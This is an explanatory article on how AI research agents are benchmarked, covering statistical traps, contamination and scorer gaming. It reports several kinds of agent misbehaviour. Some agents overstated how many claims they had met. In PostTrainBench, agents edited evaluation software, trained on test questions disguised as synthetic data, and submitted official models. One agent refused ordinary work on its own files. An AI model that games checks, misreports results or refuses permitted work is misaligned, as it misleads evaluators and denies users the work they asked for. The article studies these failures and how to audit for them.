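- Scorer: the original copy of the locked script, which runs outside the agent's folder and gives the validation loss in bits per byte.
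- Baseline: 3.438 bits per byte, the result of running the supplied training script unchanged.
- Attempts: five for each agent on each project.

To see how much one part can matter, consider the baseline. The seven projects use different measures, so Kampa and colleagues convert each result into a gain,

gain = (score − baseline) / baseline

with the sign reversed where lower scores are better, and average the seven gains. Claude Opus 4.7 came first with 0.302. Nearly half of its total came from image classification, where it raised accuracy from the baseline's 34.3% to 69.0%, a gain of 1.01. In forecasting it cut the error from 0.384 to 0.376, a gain of only 0.02, because the baseline there was already close to a strong published result of 0.375. If the image baseline had scored 60%, exactly the same work by Opus 4.7 would have earned an average of 0.179.

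### Three early benchmarks

Huang and colleagues built MLAgentBench in 2023 to test research agents such as their own. It has 13 tasks and mainly measures whether an agent can improve on a baseline by editing the code. It doesn't show how that improvement compares with what people can do.

OpenAI's *MLE-bench* (2024) compares agents with human competitors on 75 past competitions from Kaggle, a site where entrants compete to make the best predictions from a set of data. An agent wins a medal if its score would have earned one on the original leaderboard. A bronze medal requires a place in the top 40% in a competition with fewer than 250 teams, and in the top 10% in one with 1,000 or more. According to *MLEvolve* (2026), an experienced engineer could solve 22 of the competitions in under two hours each and another 38 in two to ten hours, while the other 15 would take longer. Chan reports in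 *MLE-bench* that the best agent at first won medals in 16.9% of the competitions. That agent was OpenAI's o1-preview running in AIDE, a harness that keeps a tree of candidate programs and repeatedly debugs or improves the promising ones.

METR's RE-Bench, also from 2024, has only seven tasks, but METR had human experts do them under time limits. Agents scored higher than the experts under short time limits but lower under long ones, so the experts must have gained more from extra time. A benchmark with a single time limit would have shown only one of these results.

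### MLE-bench in late 2026

The best systems now win medals in about three quarters of the MLE-bench competitions, up from one in six in 2024. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) reports a medal rate of 70.7% with the standard 24 hours and 76.0% with 48 hours. In one pass through the 75 competitions, those rates would mean 53 and 57 medals, so the second day added about four. Chen and colleagues call 76.0% the highest rate reported on the full benchmark, but Steel.dev's *Coding agent benchmark*, a third-party list, has Disarray at 77.78%. Disarray combines four models from around the end of 2025.

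An agent that earns a medal on MLE-bench has not competed with the original entrants on equal terms. The entrants typically had weeks or months, while an agent gets a day. The agent can use methods invented since the competition, and it may have seen winning solutions in its training data. MLE-bench also splits the data into new training and test sets, so agents and entrants don't predict exactly the same examples.

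Comparing two systems is also risky because researchers vary nearly every part of the benchmark. The recommended hardware includes an A10 GPU, but in *MLExpert* (2026), each agent had a much faster H200 and only 12 hours. The harness also affects results. In the same experiment, a small model called Nex-N2.5-mini was tested on MLE-bench Lite, the 22 easiest competitions. It won medals in 47.0% of attempts in a harness built for machine learning and 36.4% in Claude Code.

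The meaning of "attempt" also varies. *Why Solve It Twice?* (2026) describes a system that won medals in 9 of the 22 Lite competitions (40.9%) when it started without skills stored from earlier work. It won medals in 17 (77.3%) over a campaign of several phases in which it stored and reused such skills. The higher figure is legitimate because the system never saw the test answers, but it reflects performance after practice. A user with a new problem should expect a result closer to the lower figure.

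*ScienceFlow* (2026) ran its agent three times on all 75 competitions. Counting a competition as a success if any of the three runs won a medal, the agent had succeeded in 35 after four hours and in 54, or 72.0%, by the end. This way of counting is a form of pass@k and favours the agent, so 72.0% is not clearly better than the 70.7% above. An agent that wins a medal every time in 40 competitions, half the time in 20 and never in the other 15 averages 66.7% per run, but would score roughly 77% over three runs counted this way. For this reason, *ScienceFlow* reports the 72.0% only as a description and uses the average of the three runs for its main comparison.

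The instructions with the *MLE-bench* code recommend doing at least three runs and reporting the mean with its standard error. Many researchers can't afford this. *Praxist* (2026), for example, runs each agent only once on each of the 75 competitions, so its results can't show how much an agent's medal rate would vary between runs.

The choice of scoring method can also reverse a ranking. In one comparison in *MLE-World* (2026), an agent called Base AIDE won gold with 11.8% of its submissions and another agent, Fusion, with 5.9%, a difference of about three submissions. But Fusion produced a valid submission 96.1% of the time, against 78.4% for Base AIDE, and on average it placed 10.4 percentile points higher on the human leaderboards. Medals also depend on how scores are distributed on the leaderboard. In a competition to spot cacti in aerial photographs, 150 teams tied with a perfect score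 of 1, so a submission that scored 0.99996 won no medal.

### The mean and the best attempt

1GC-7RC avoids some of these problems because every agent gets the same tasks, time limits and GPU. Kampa and colleagues tested seven agents in April 2026, with 245 attempts in total. Claude Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 ran in Claude Code, GPT-5.5 ran in Codex, and the other three ran in OpenCode, an open-source harness.

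| Agent | Shakespeare: valid attempts | Shakespeare: mean (lower is better) | Shakespeare: best | Average gain, from mean scores | Average gain, from best scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | 5 of 5 | 2.086 | 2.055 | 0.302 | 0.325 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 3 of 5 | 2.233 | 2.111 | 0.293 | 0.320 |
| GPT-5.5 | 5 of 5 | 2.096 | 1.973 | 0.287 | 0.325 |
| Opus 4.6 | 4 of 5 | 2.180 | 2.166 | 0.281 | 0.315 |
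| Kimi K2.6 | 5 of 5 | 2.174 | 2.131 | 0.233 | 0.292 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 5 of 5 | 2.564 | 2.231 | 0.190 | 0.257 |
| Qwen 3.6+ | 4 of 5 | 2.297 | 2.129 | 0.188 | 0.273 |

On Shakespeare, Opus 4.7 scored better on average than GPT-5.5, although GPT-5.5's best attempt beat Opus 4.7's. GPT-5.5's five attempts averaged 2.096, but one scored 1.973, so the other four must have averaged about 2.127. According to the record of the attempts, GPT-5.5 got its best score the one time it trained four small language models and blended their predictions, with a simpler statistical model as a fallback.

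Opus 4.7 has the better mean, so it suits someone who will run an agent once and use whatever it produces. GPT-5.5 has the better best-of-five score, which matters more to someone who can pay for five attempts and has a trustworthy score for choosing among them. The best attempt also shows whether an agent can reach a given score at all, but it is less stable than the mean. If GPT-5.5 has a one-in-five chance of using the blend on each attempt, a repeat of the five attempts would contain no blend about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), and Opus 4.7 might then lead on both measures.

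The best score also rises with the number of attempts, even if the agent stays the same. If scores follow a bell curve, then on average

best of *k* attempts ≈ mean + c × standard deviation

where c is about 0.85 for three attempts, 1.16 for five and 1.54 for ten. A best of ten should never stand beside a best of three. Because the standard deviation multiplies c, erratic agents benefit most. Qwen 3.6+ is last on the mean, but its best scores put it ahead of Kimi K2.5.

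Choosing the best attempt partly selects for luck, as it does with validation scores. On four of the seven projects, including Shakespeare, the official score is a validation score, which the agent can calculate as often as it likes during the attempt. The evaluation harness keeps the agent's best saved model. All the figures for these four projects are therefore probably a little too high, and the figures for the best attempts are probably further off.

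Another weakness of the means is that they leave out attempts without a valid score. Two of Sonnet 4.6's Shakespeare models trained properly, but the agent saved them in a form the scorer couldn't load. Opus 4.7 once refused to work on the image project, apparently because it mistook its own files for someone else's suspicious code. If each failed attempt counted as no improvement over the baseline, Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6 would both drop to about 0.273. GPT-5.5, which never failed, would keep its 0.287 and move from third place to first. A user who gets nothing from a failed attempt would probably prefer this way of counting.

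Qwen 3.6+ launched the most training scripts, up to 36 in one attempt, and got the lowest score, while Opus 4.7 launched about 40% fewer and got the highest. All 36 of those scripts used the same basic type of network with different settings, whereas Opus 4.7 usually tried several types and then concentrated on one. GPT-5.5 used only half of its time on average, so it may have been capable of higher scores. The three lowest-ranked agents were the only ones that ran in OpenCode. No model was run in two harnesses, so we can't tell how much of the gap is due to the models.

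### Beating a published method

Many of the 1GC-7RC projects reward an agent for applying well-known techniques competently. *ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) instead requires the agent to devise its own method. It uses five papers that earned distinctions at leading conferences in 2025 and removes each paper's new method from its code, leaving the data, the scorer and the older methods that the paper used for comparison. The agent has to beat the strongest of these older methods, and the removed method's score shows what the human researchers achieved. Every task runs on one GPU, whereas RE-Bench can require up to eight H100s.

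An agent based on GPT-5 made three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 worth of tokens per attempt. The table gives one measure for each task, and higher is better for all of them.

| Task | Mean of three | Best of three | Strongest baseline | Published method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning new image classes without forgetting old ones | 30.8 | 80.4 | 86.8 | 88.0 |
| Processing text about materials | 14.0 | 41.9 | 84.4 | 85.4 |
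| Matching images to captions | 37.4 | 59.0 | 60.7 | 63.4 |
| Explaining predictions about time series | 0.329 | 0.589 | 0.448 | 0.463 |
| Learning by trial and error in simulations | 580 | 1,407 | 3,395 | 4,102 |

These means count failed attempts as zero, unlike those in 1GC-7RC. On the materials task, one attempt scored 41.9 and the other two produced no valid result, so the mean is 14.0. The means therefore partly reflect how often the agent finished. Across all 15 attempts, it completed only 26.5% of the sub-tasks, such as running its method on each of a paper's datasets.

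Only one of the 15 attempts beat the strongest baseline. In that attempt, the agent found a new way to explain time-series predictions and also outscored the published method, which had been highlighted at ICML 2025, a major machine-learning conference. This is good evidence that agents can sometimes produce a competitive research idea and make it work. But the task has two main measures of success, and the table shows only the one on which the agent did well. The agent scored 31% above the strongest baseline on that measure and 8% below it on the other (0.525 against 0.573). The reported improvement of 11.5% is the average of these two changes. If the benchmark had required an improvement on both measures, none of the 15 attempts would have succeeded.

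Garikaparthi and colleagues also express each score as a fraction of the published method's score, and they warn that this can make an agent look better than it is. On the first task, the agent's best attempt reached 91% of the published accuracy, but the baseline, whose code the agent already had, reaches 99%.

Progress usually levelled off after about nine hours. When the researchers gave the best attempt at each task another 12 hours and $10, the results did not improve. This fits RE-Bench's finding that agents make poor use of long time budgets, although this study did not test people under the same limits.

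The researchers then tested whether the agent lacked ideas or the ability to carry them out. They told it the central idea of each published method and let it try again. It still failed to beat the baselines, so better ideas alone would not have been enough. On the simulation task, it described the right plan, which was to train a model that generates extra practice data, but the model never generated any. The agent was also short of ideas when left to itself. In more than 20 attempts at the first task, every method it proposed was a version of the same approach.

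Some of the failures in execution were also failures of judgment. In one attempt with Claude Code and Opus 4.5, training crashed and the log file stopped changing at 12:57. That evening the agent checked the file six times in an hour and a half. It noted that the time stamp had not changed, decided that the output was probably delayed, and kept waiting. Codex with GPT-5.2-Codex did better overall than Claude Code but had similar weaknesses. All the models date from 2025, so the results are a poor guide to how models from late 2026 would do on the same tasks.

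### When every part has to be right

A competition score gives credit for any improvement, but one error in an experiment can make its conclusion worthless. Some benchmarks therefore give credit only if every part of the experiment is right, which leads to very low scores.

*EXP-Bench* (Kon, Liu and colleagues, 2025) contains 461 experiments from 51 papers presented at two major conferences in 2024. The agent receives a research question, an outline of the method, and the paper's code with the relevant parts removed. It has to design the experiment, write the code, run it and draw a conclusion. A language model compares the agent's work with the paper, and a separate check tests whether the code runs.

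The best agent was OpenAI's o3-mini in OpenHands, an open-source harness. It scored 18.4% for design, 20.3% for implementation and 21.0% for conclusions, and its code ran 15.0% of the time. But it got everything right in only 0.5% of experiments, or about two of the 420 in which Kon and colleagues had checked whether the code ran. On average across agents, 20.6% of the checked attempts passed a first check for forbidden shortcuts, such as opening the paper or inventing data. Only 3.7% also had a correct design and conclusion. Also requiring a correct implementation reduced this to 0.4%, and requiring code that runs reduced it to 0.2%.

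All-or-nothing grading explains most of the low scores. Each experiment has about 28 separately graded items. If an agent gets each item right 95% of the time, and mistakes are independent, it gets all 28 right in 0.95²⁸, or 24%, of experiments. At 80% per item, the figure is 0.2%. Real mistakes tend to cluster in hard experiments, so complete successes are somewhat more common than this formula predicts. Still, an agent can do fairly good work on most of the parts and score near zero on an all-or-nothing benchmark.

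The 0.5% also depends on the agents' working conditions. They had at most 40 minutes per experiment, and 29% of the failures Kon and colleagues recorded in running the code involved missing or misconfigured software. In ResearchGym, by contrast, the researchers install the necessary software beforehand so that such problems don't obscure the agent's research ability. The models are also several generations old, so the 0.5% is not a measure of current agents.

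*ResearchFlow-Eval* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, October 2026) tested much newer systems. Each system was given the research problem and core idea of a paper about decoding movements from brain recordings. It then had 72 hours and one GPU to go through seven stages, from reviewing the literature to writing a paper. It also had to establish ten claims, each with a fixed criterion. Four concerned what the method had to do, and six concerned what the experiments had to show. Nine systems each went through the whole process twice, and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, judged every run.

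The systems scored 60.9 out of 100 on average for design and planning, but 42.2 for carrying out the experiments. Codex with GPT-6 Astra had the best overall score, 70.6, compared with 45.0 for Codex with GPT-5.5. Newer models did much better, but even they rarely established the claims. In Opus 5's grading of the first round of runs, the nine systems together met 14 of 90 criteria, and no system met more than four of its ten.

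The main experimental claim shows why this is so difficult. It required the new decoder to outperform every baseline on the recordings from all three subjects. GPT-5.6 Sol worked on this claim six times and raised the decoder's score for one subject from 0.49 to 0.54, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction. The claim remained unproven because the decoder still did not beat every baseline for all three subjects, though an ordinary benchmark would have counted the higher score as steady progress.

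The systems greatly overstated their success. In the first round, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra each reported meeting eight claims but had met only three and four, respectively. GPT-5.6 Sol met its third claim after about 16 minutes of experiments and met no more, but its reported total rose to eight over the next hour and a quarter. The five additional claims were false or unsupported.

Extra structure didn't improve scores. Adding two collections of research skills to Codex with GPT-5.5 lowered its overall score slightly, to 43.0 and 39.2. Two systems that organise the whole research process around the same model scored 37.3 and 21.4. The lowest-scoring system stopped at the same point in both runs, once because of a missing software import and once because it misidentified the dataset.

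Jiang and colleagues also had three of the systems do each stage separately, starting from what the paper's researchers had produced in the earlier stages. Their scores for carrying out the experiments rose by 19 to 31 points. Much of the weakness in execution therefore came from plans that looked good enough to the judges but were hard to turn into convincing experiments.

The exact number of claims met is uncertain because the two judges disagreed. Opus 5 counted 14 in the first round and 16 in the second, while GPT-6 Astra counted 5 and 9. Both judges compared the work with a single paper, so they may have undervalued sound approaches that the paper did not take. On a second paper, the systems met 25 of 88 claims.

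## False gains: chance, known answers and gamed scorers

A score can rise even when nothing has improved. The run may have been lucky, the answers may already have been in the training data, or the agent may have raised the score without doing the task. The systems in ResearchFlow-Eval overstated their results, but these false gains can mislead people even when an agent reports every score accurately.

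### The best of 100 useless changes

Suppose an agent tries 100 changes to a training script, and none has any effect. The scores still vary from run to run, with a standard deviation of s. If they follow a bell curve, and Φ(x) is the probability that one run scores less than x standard deviations above the average, then the probability that all 100 runs do is Φ(x)¹⁰⁰.

This equals one half when Φ(x) = 0.9931, or x = 2.46. So the best of the 100 runs has an even chance of looking at least 2.46s better than the original code, and on average it looks about 2.5s better. In the Shakespeare example, s was about 0.006. The best of a hundred useless changes would therefore appear to cut the loss by about 0.015, which is five times the gap between the averages for the two learning rates.

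A loop that keeps every apparent gain makes this luck look like steady progress. Say the agent runs the original code once and then keeps any change that beats the best score so far. When no change has an effect, every run up to that point is equally likely to be the best one. The agent therefore keeps the first change with probability 1/2, the second with probability 1/3, and so on. Over 100 changes, the expected number it keeps is

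1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/101 ≈ 4.2

The log then shows about four improvements, most of them early, much like the log of a real project in which good ideas are running out.

A lucky record also makes the loop reject real improvements. If the best score is 2.5s above the code's true average, a change that raises that average by s still needs 1.5s of luck to beat the record, which happens only about 7% of the time. The experimenter can prevent this by rerunning the current best version with new seeds and using the average as the score to beat.

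The number of changes an agent keeps is therefore weak evidence, and the size of the gain matters more. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (Ning, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports results from loops of this kind on three training tasks. Of 1,197 trials, the agents kept 45. Another 592 ran properly without improving the score, and the rest crashed or broke a limit on size, time or accuracy. On one task the agents kept 36 changes in 900 trials, when luck alone would give about six. On another, a 12-layer version of nanochat, they kept five in 200, about as many as luck would give, but the CORE score rose from 0.1618 to 0.2244. Karpathy's seven identical runs of a larger nanochat model had differed by at most 0.0165, so a gain of 0.063 is very unlikely to be luck, even though the starting score came from a single run.

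### How many seeds are enough

The average of n runs has a standard deviation of s/√n, so the difference between two such averages has a standard deviation of s√(2/n). A test at the 5% level counts a difference as real only if it is more than 1.96 times that size. To pass the test 80% of the time, the true gain d has to be larger by another 0.84 standard deviations:

d = (1.96 + 0.84) × s√(2/n)

Solving for n gives

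n = 2 × 2.8² × (s/d)² ≈ 16 × (s/d)²

A gain of size s therefore takes about 16 seeds for each version, or 32 runs in total. A gain of 2s takes only four seeds for each version, while a gain of half s takes 64. (The true numbers are slightly higher, because the experimenter usually has to estimate s from the same runs.)

With five seeds for each learning rate, the Shakespeare experiment could reliably detect only gains of about 0.011 (1.8 standard deviations) or more. The observed difference was 0.003. If that difference is real, confirming it would take about 64 seeds for each learning rate and more than six hours of training.

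Repeating every run this often is rarely practical. In autoresearch, where a run takes five minutes, 16 seeds for each of 100 changes would take five and a half days. Screening every change with one run and then repeating only the best few takes much less time. These repeats need new seeds, and the average must leave out the original run, because the change may have been selected only for a lucky score. Testing several finalists also raises the chance that at least one will look better by luck. With five finalists, testing each at the 1% level keeps the overall chance of a false gain at about 5% or less, but raises the number of seeds needed for each version to about 24.

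### Searching the same data too often

New seeds do not help if the agent has fitted its changes to the validation set. Suppose this set has 1,000 questions and a model's true accuracy is 80%. The choice of questions alone gives the measured accuracy a standard error of

√(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000) ≈ 1.3 percentage points

so the best of 100 equally good and unrelated models would look about 3.2 points better than it is. Versions of the same model make many of the same mistakes, which makes the error smaller in practice. But it doesn't shrink with more seeds, because every run faces the same 1,000 questions. A test set that the agent has never used gives an honest figure, though only once. An experimenter who sees a disappointing test score, goes back and tries the next version has started to use the test set for validation.

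Agents that analyse data for scientists have the same problem. Scientists usually call a result significant if its p-value is at most 0.05. The p-value is the probability of a result at least that strong if there is no real effect. This threshold limits false alarms to 5% only when the analyst chooses the analysis before looking at the data. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, gave four agents simulated data with no real effects and asked for a compelling finding. The agents reported a significant result between 54% and 98% of the time. The lowest rate, from Claude Opus 5.5, is what someone would get by running 15 independent tests and reporting the best one. The rates would probably be lower with a more neutral instruction, since asking for a compelling finding encourages such a search.

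Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that relies on being able to reset an agent and run it again, which nobody can do with a human analyst. Once the agent has chosen an analysis and written the code for it, the researchers

- draw many random subsamples of the data and run that code on each, to see where the result looks as favourable as the original one;
- run the agent from the beginning on the subsamples and record how often it chooses the same analysis;
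- divide how often it chooses that analysis on favourable subsamples by how often it chooses it overall.

The result of this division is the selection multiplier, λ. By Bayes' rule, the probability of such a small p-value, given that the agent chose this analysis, is

corrected p = λ × p

If the agent's choice doesn't depend on the results, λ is 1 and the p-value doesn't change. If λ is 2.42, a reported p-value of 0.03 becomes 0.073, which is no longer significant.

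The 2.42 comes from a real case in which GPT-6-Luna analysed data on immigration and support for welfare. The agent had explicitly tried to restrain its own search, but this attempt at restraint was a poor guide to its behaviour. Claude Sonnet 5.5, by contrast, consistently chose the same analysis on data from a well-known 1994 study of the minimum wage. Some agents also tried to correct their p-values for the number of analyses they had considered, but this did not work because the list of analyses depended on what they had seen in the data.

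In simulations, the correction brought false alarms down to close to 5%. It assumes that the agent's choices become stable as the dataset grows and that the agent accurately reports which analysis it ran. It also assumes that nobody changes the prompt after seeing a result, though many researchers will find it hard not to. For most machine-learning experiments, new seeds or new test data are a simpler remedy. The correction is most useful when nobody can collect more data, as with a decades-old survey.

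### When the answers are already known

Contamination is direct when a test's own questions and answers are in a model's training data, or when an agent finds them online during an attempt. It is indirect when the training data contain reworded questions, problems derived from the test, or examples written to resemble it. A search for exact copies finds only direct contamination.

Even a modest amount of contamination matters. If a model can really solve a share a of the tasks and also knows the answers to a random share c of them, then

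score = a + c(1 − a)

Suppose a model can solve half the tasks in a benchmark and has also memorized the answers to a fifth of them, split evenly between tasks it could and couldn't otherwise solve. It would score 60% and appear ten points better than an equally capable model that hadn't memorized any answers.

New tasks help because a model can't have memorised a task written after it was trained, but it may have memorised the problem the task is based on. In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) had Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model write new benchmarks for research agents. A language model that reviewed the drafts flagged two debugging tasks as using textbook mistakes that programmers had long discussed online and the tested models had probably memorised. In another draft, the files supplied with the task revealed the answers. Once a new task is published, models trained later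 may memorise it too.

Evaluators can also limit a test to tasks that appeared after the model's training cut-off. This works for one model at a time, because the next model will have a later cut-off and may have seen the same tasks. The cut-off date a company gives may also apply only to the main body of training text, while later stages of training can include newer material.

Private tasks stay useful longer than public ones, but outsiders cannot inspect them for faults. Evaluators also send the tasks to the model's provider each time they use them, unless they run the model on their own computers.

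Blocking internet access stops an agent from looking up a solution but not from remembering one. It also makes many tasks less realistic, since programmers look things up all the time. Evaluators can instead allow web access and penalise its misuse. According to *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026), Artificial Analysis began in August 2026 to give zero to Terminal-Bench attempts that it flags for reward hacking, including fetching a reference solution from the web. Fetching a solution is then both contamination and reward hacking, and someone has to examine what the agent did to catch it.

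### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) provides some of the most detailed evidence of reward hacking in machine-learning experiments. The benchmark tests whether agents can carry out post-training on their own. Post-training is the further training that turns a base model, which has only learned to predict text, into an assistant that follows instructions and answers in a usable form.

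The agent gets a small base model, one target benchmark, internet access, and ten hours on one H100 GPU. It receives no starter code or training data. Four base models, with 1.7 to 4 billion parameters, are each paired with seven benchmarks in areas such as mathematics, programming and health advice, for 28 combinations. The agent may not train on the benchmark's test data, change the evaluation software, or submit a different model. For all 28 combinations, computing costs up to about $840 and tokens cost from under $35 to about $910, depending on the agent.

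The human reference is the official version of each model, which its developer post-trained. The overall score is an average that weights each benchmark in proportion to 1 / (official score − base score).

| Who did the post-training | Agent's model released | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody (base models) | – | 7.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 9.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 17.1% |
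| Nobody (base models with a few worked examples in the prompt) | – | 18.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 23.2% |
| The models' makers | – | 51.1% |

The scores more than doubled in about half a year, but part of the gain comes only from better formatting. Base models often fail because they put the answer in the wrong form. On GPQA, a multiple-choice science test, they scored 8.5%, although random guessing would give 25%. Opus 4.6 raised this to 25.5%. Under the benchmark's weights, that change accounts for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's total gain over the base models. Rank and colleagues expect agents to reach about 30% fairly easily by teaching models to follow instructions and format their answers, but to need more difficult methods to go further.

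Agents beat the official models in a few cases. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained one model to 89% on BFCL, a test of calling software functions, where the official version scored 67%. The agent had to prepare its model only for this test, while the official model also had to be good at other tasks.

Later scores are higher, but they come from different set-ups. *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports 36.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 30.8% for Claude Opus 4.8 on one of the four base models. The official version of that model scored 44.8%. Scores also depend on the harness. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7% in OpenAI's Codex but only 7.7% in OpenCode, and *EvoMaster* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) reports scores between 12.0% and 15.9% for GPT-5.4 in four harnesses.

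### What the agents did to the score

In early trials with simpler instructions, one agent altered the evaluation software to inflate its score, and another downloaded a finished model instead of training the base model. Rank and colleagues tightened the instructions and added a language-model judge that examines each run's code, training scripts and data. If the judge finds cheating, the run gets the base model's score.

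In a later group of agents, the judge flagged contamination 23 times across five agents. The most common violation was training directly on the benchmark's questions. Some agents instead presented copied questions as synthetic examples, wrote training data to match the exact questions a model had failed, or used a public dataset with problems derived from the test. One agent gave up on training and submitted the official model.

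Opus 4.6 had the best score and the most flags, 12 in 84 runs. Eight of those flags came from its 12 runs on HumanEval, a programming test. Rank and colleagues suggest that more capable agents are better at finding ways to cheat. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak, because Gemini 3.1 Pro had the second-best score, 21.6%, and no flags.

Some violations look more like mistakes than cheating. The public BFCL data has a part labelled "train" that contains the test questions, and GPT-5.1 Codex Max often used it without noticing. The same agent once acknowledged a rule against generating training data with OpenAI's models, then broke it more than four hours later. By then the rule had probably dropped out of its context window. Intent matters when deciding how far to trust an agent, but the score gain is false whether or not the agent meant to cheat.

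Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may miss violations or raise false alarms, and some problems surfaced only later. According to the changelog on the PostTrainBench website, the organisers had to repeat runs by five agents in March 2026 because the agents had edited the chat template, a file that determines how a conversation is laid out for the model.

### Checking a suspicious gain

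An agent cannot simply print a better score if a separate program computes it. In one task, Ning and colleagues asked agents to train an image classifier faster, and measured the time with a script outside the code that the agents could edit. Evaluators can also rerun the submitted code on a clean machine with the original scorer. This exposes altered scorers and invented results, as well as lucky results if the evaluators use new random seeds. It does not expose code that trains on the test's answers, because the code will train on them again in the second run.

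A held-out test can expose this, but only if its questions are new to the agent. PostTrainBench's final tests are public benchmarks, so an agent with internet access can find them. Held-out tests also work for tasks without ordinary questions and answers. When Li and colleagues asked their agent to write difficult benchmarks, it could have exploited particular weaknesses of the two models it was testing against. They therefore also tried each version on a third model, whose results the agent never saw. On one benchmark, which the agent wrote with detailed human guidance, the first two models scored 43.5 and 51.2 and the third scored 39.1, so the benchmark was evidently difficult for more than the two models used to develop it.

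Log audits can show how an agent got its score. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to judge whether each relevant action broke a stated rule. The model votes three times on each question, and a program checks that every passage it quotes is in the log. The rules also cover statistical tricks, such as choosing a seed because of its score. A run scores 1 with no violations and 0.5 with one. On PostTrainBench, the averages for six models ranged from 0.77 to 0.96. Shi and colleagues also repeated their full scoring, which covers other aspects of how agents handle evidence as well. A score typically changed by 0.04 with the same judge model and by 0.08 with a different one. The method is therefore fairly consistent, though this doesn't show that its judgments are correct.

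An audit can flag honest runs as cheating. Suppose 12 of 84 runs involve cheating, and an audit catches 11 of them but also flags 5% of the other 72. It would then flag about four honest runs, and roughly a quarter of its flags would be wrong.

Audits are especially difficult when a cheating agent mostly does ordinary work. If only one of the 300 commands in a log breaks a rule, an auditor that wrongly flags 1% of commands will raise about three false alarms for the one real violation. Li and colleagues built HackBench, a benchmark that tests whether research agents can locate reward hacking, and conclude that current agents do not do this well enough.

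Estimates of how often agents cheat vary widely with the tasks and instructions. *BAITBENCH* (2026) plants optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and has two language models judge the runs. The agents' reward-hacking rates ranged from 20.8% to 76.1%. Because the tasks were designed to tempt the agents, these rates don't estimate how often they cheat in ordinary work. Adding a rule about validation to the instructions lowered GPT-5.4's rate from 62.2% to 37.8% but changed the other agents' rates less. The 20.8% rate, for a Kimi model, is partly misleading because many of its runs recorded no experiments. Among the runs that did, the rate was 46.8%.

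Reward-hacking rates from different benchmarks may not measure the same thing. *BenchShield* (2026), which draws on more than 31,000 agent runs, notes that benchmarks differ on whether to count a failed attempt to cheat, and on whether to count an agent that tries a forbidden shortcut, abandons it, and then solves the task properly.

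## Comparing agents with human experts at equal cost

A gain can pass all these checks and still cost more than it is worth. Whether an agent was worth its cost depends on what people would have achieved with the same money, and researchers know this for very few machine-learning problems. The NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible, has a long enough history for them to estimate it.

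### The NanoGPT speedrun

Each contestant uses eight H100 GPUs to train a model on FineWeb, a large collection of web text, until its validation loss falls to 3.28. The model started as the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, but contestants may change its design, the optimizer, the settings and the low-level GPU code. They submit each new version as a pull request.

The same code runs at slightly different speeds on different machines, so the contest measures how much time a change saves on one machine and subtracts that from the record. In an example from METR, the record was 86.10 seconds, but the same code took 86.74 seconds on the next contestant's machine. The new changes cut that to 86.22 seconds, a difference of 0.52 seconds, so the official record became 85.58 seconds. Contestants must also show over repeated runs that the model reaches the target loss.

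Between May 2024 and March 2026, 36 contributors to the speedrun set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes, a 31-fold speedup. In April 2026, METR graded every record, with help from Claude Code, on how hard the idea was to think of and where it came from. Shallow ideas include tuning a setting or upgrading a software library, while moderate ideas take some expertise to adapt. Deep ideas are new or come from an unexpected field, and breakthroughs are new research that others widely adopt. Muon, an optimizer invented for the speedrun, counts as a breakthrough because the makers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used it to train much larger models.

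Shallow and moderate ideas produced a 21-fold speedup. Record 12, for example, made training 30% faster by switching to a newly released function in PyTorch, a standard machine-learning library. Ideas that contributors imported unchanged produced a 6.7-fold speedup, ideas they adapted 3.0-fold, and ideas they invented 1.6-fold. These three factors multiply to about 32, close to the total speedup. Muon was the only invention among the first 20 records. A third of the later records were inventions, probably because contributors had already used most of the known techniques that worked.

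### Four records credited to agents

The official history credits each of four records to an AI agent and a person. Companies built all four agents specifically for research and optimization, unlike general tools such as Claude Code.

| Record | Agent | What changed |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | How the GPUs divide the training work, and some connections that skip layers |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation combined into one GPU program |
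| 69 | Aster | How the GPU code reads and writes memory |
| 72 | Station | A higher minimum learning rate, and shorter texts early in training |

Station also discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the settings, a bug that people had missed for months.

METR rated all four ideas as shallow or moderate and none as invented. This is weak evidence that agents have shallower ideas than people. If a third of recent records are inventions, four records chosen at random would include none about 20% of the time ((2/3)⁴ ≈ 0.20). METR concludes that the four ideas look much like recent human contributions.

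The records also don't show what the agents could do alone or what that would cost. Each record has a human co-author, and nobody has published how much that person guided the agent, how many attempts failed, or how much computing the agent used. The history would list a company that spent $100 the same way as one that spent $100,000.

### Progress recovered and progress copied

Starting new agents from a known point in the speedrun's history removes some of this uncertainty. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, published in 2025, asked agents to reproduce 19 of the records, sometimes giving them pseudocode or a short paper describing the idea. *NanoGPT-Bench*, by Intology, the company behind Locus, measures how much of the human progress agents can make on their own. According to Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, an agent gets about 2.7 days on a machine with eight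 H100s and no internet access, and Intology compares the agent's speedup with the one people achieved in five months.

The best result was 9.3% of the progress that human experts made. Doroshenko (2026), in *AI Benchmark Digest*, attributes it to Claude Opus 4.6, the better of the two models listed. The agents used most of their compute to tune settings. Claude Code and Karpathy's autoresearch considered new algorithms more often than Codex did, but they usually avoided implementing them.

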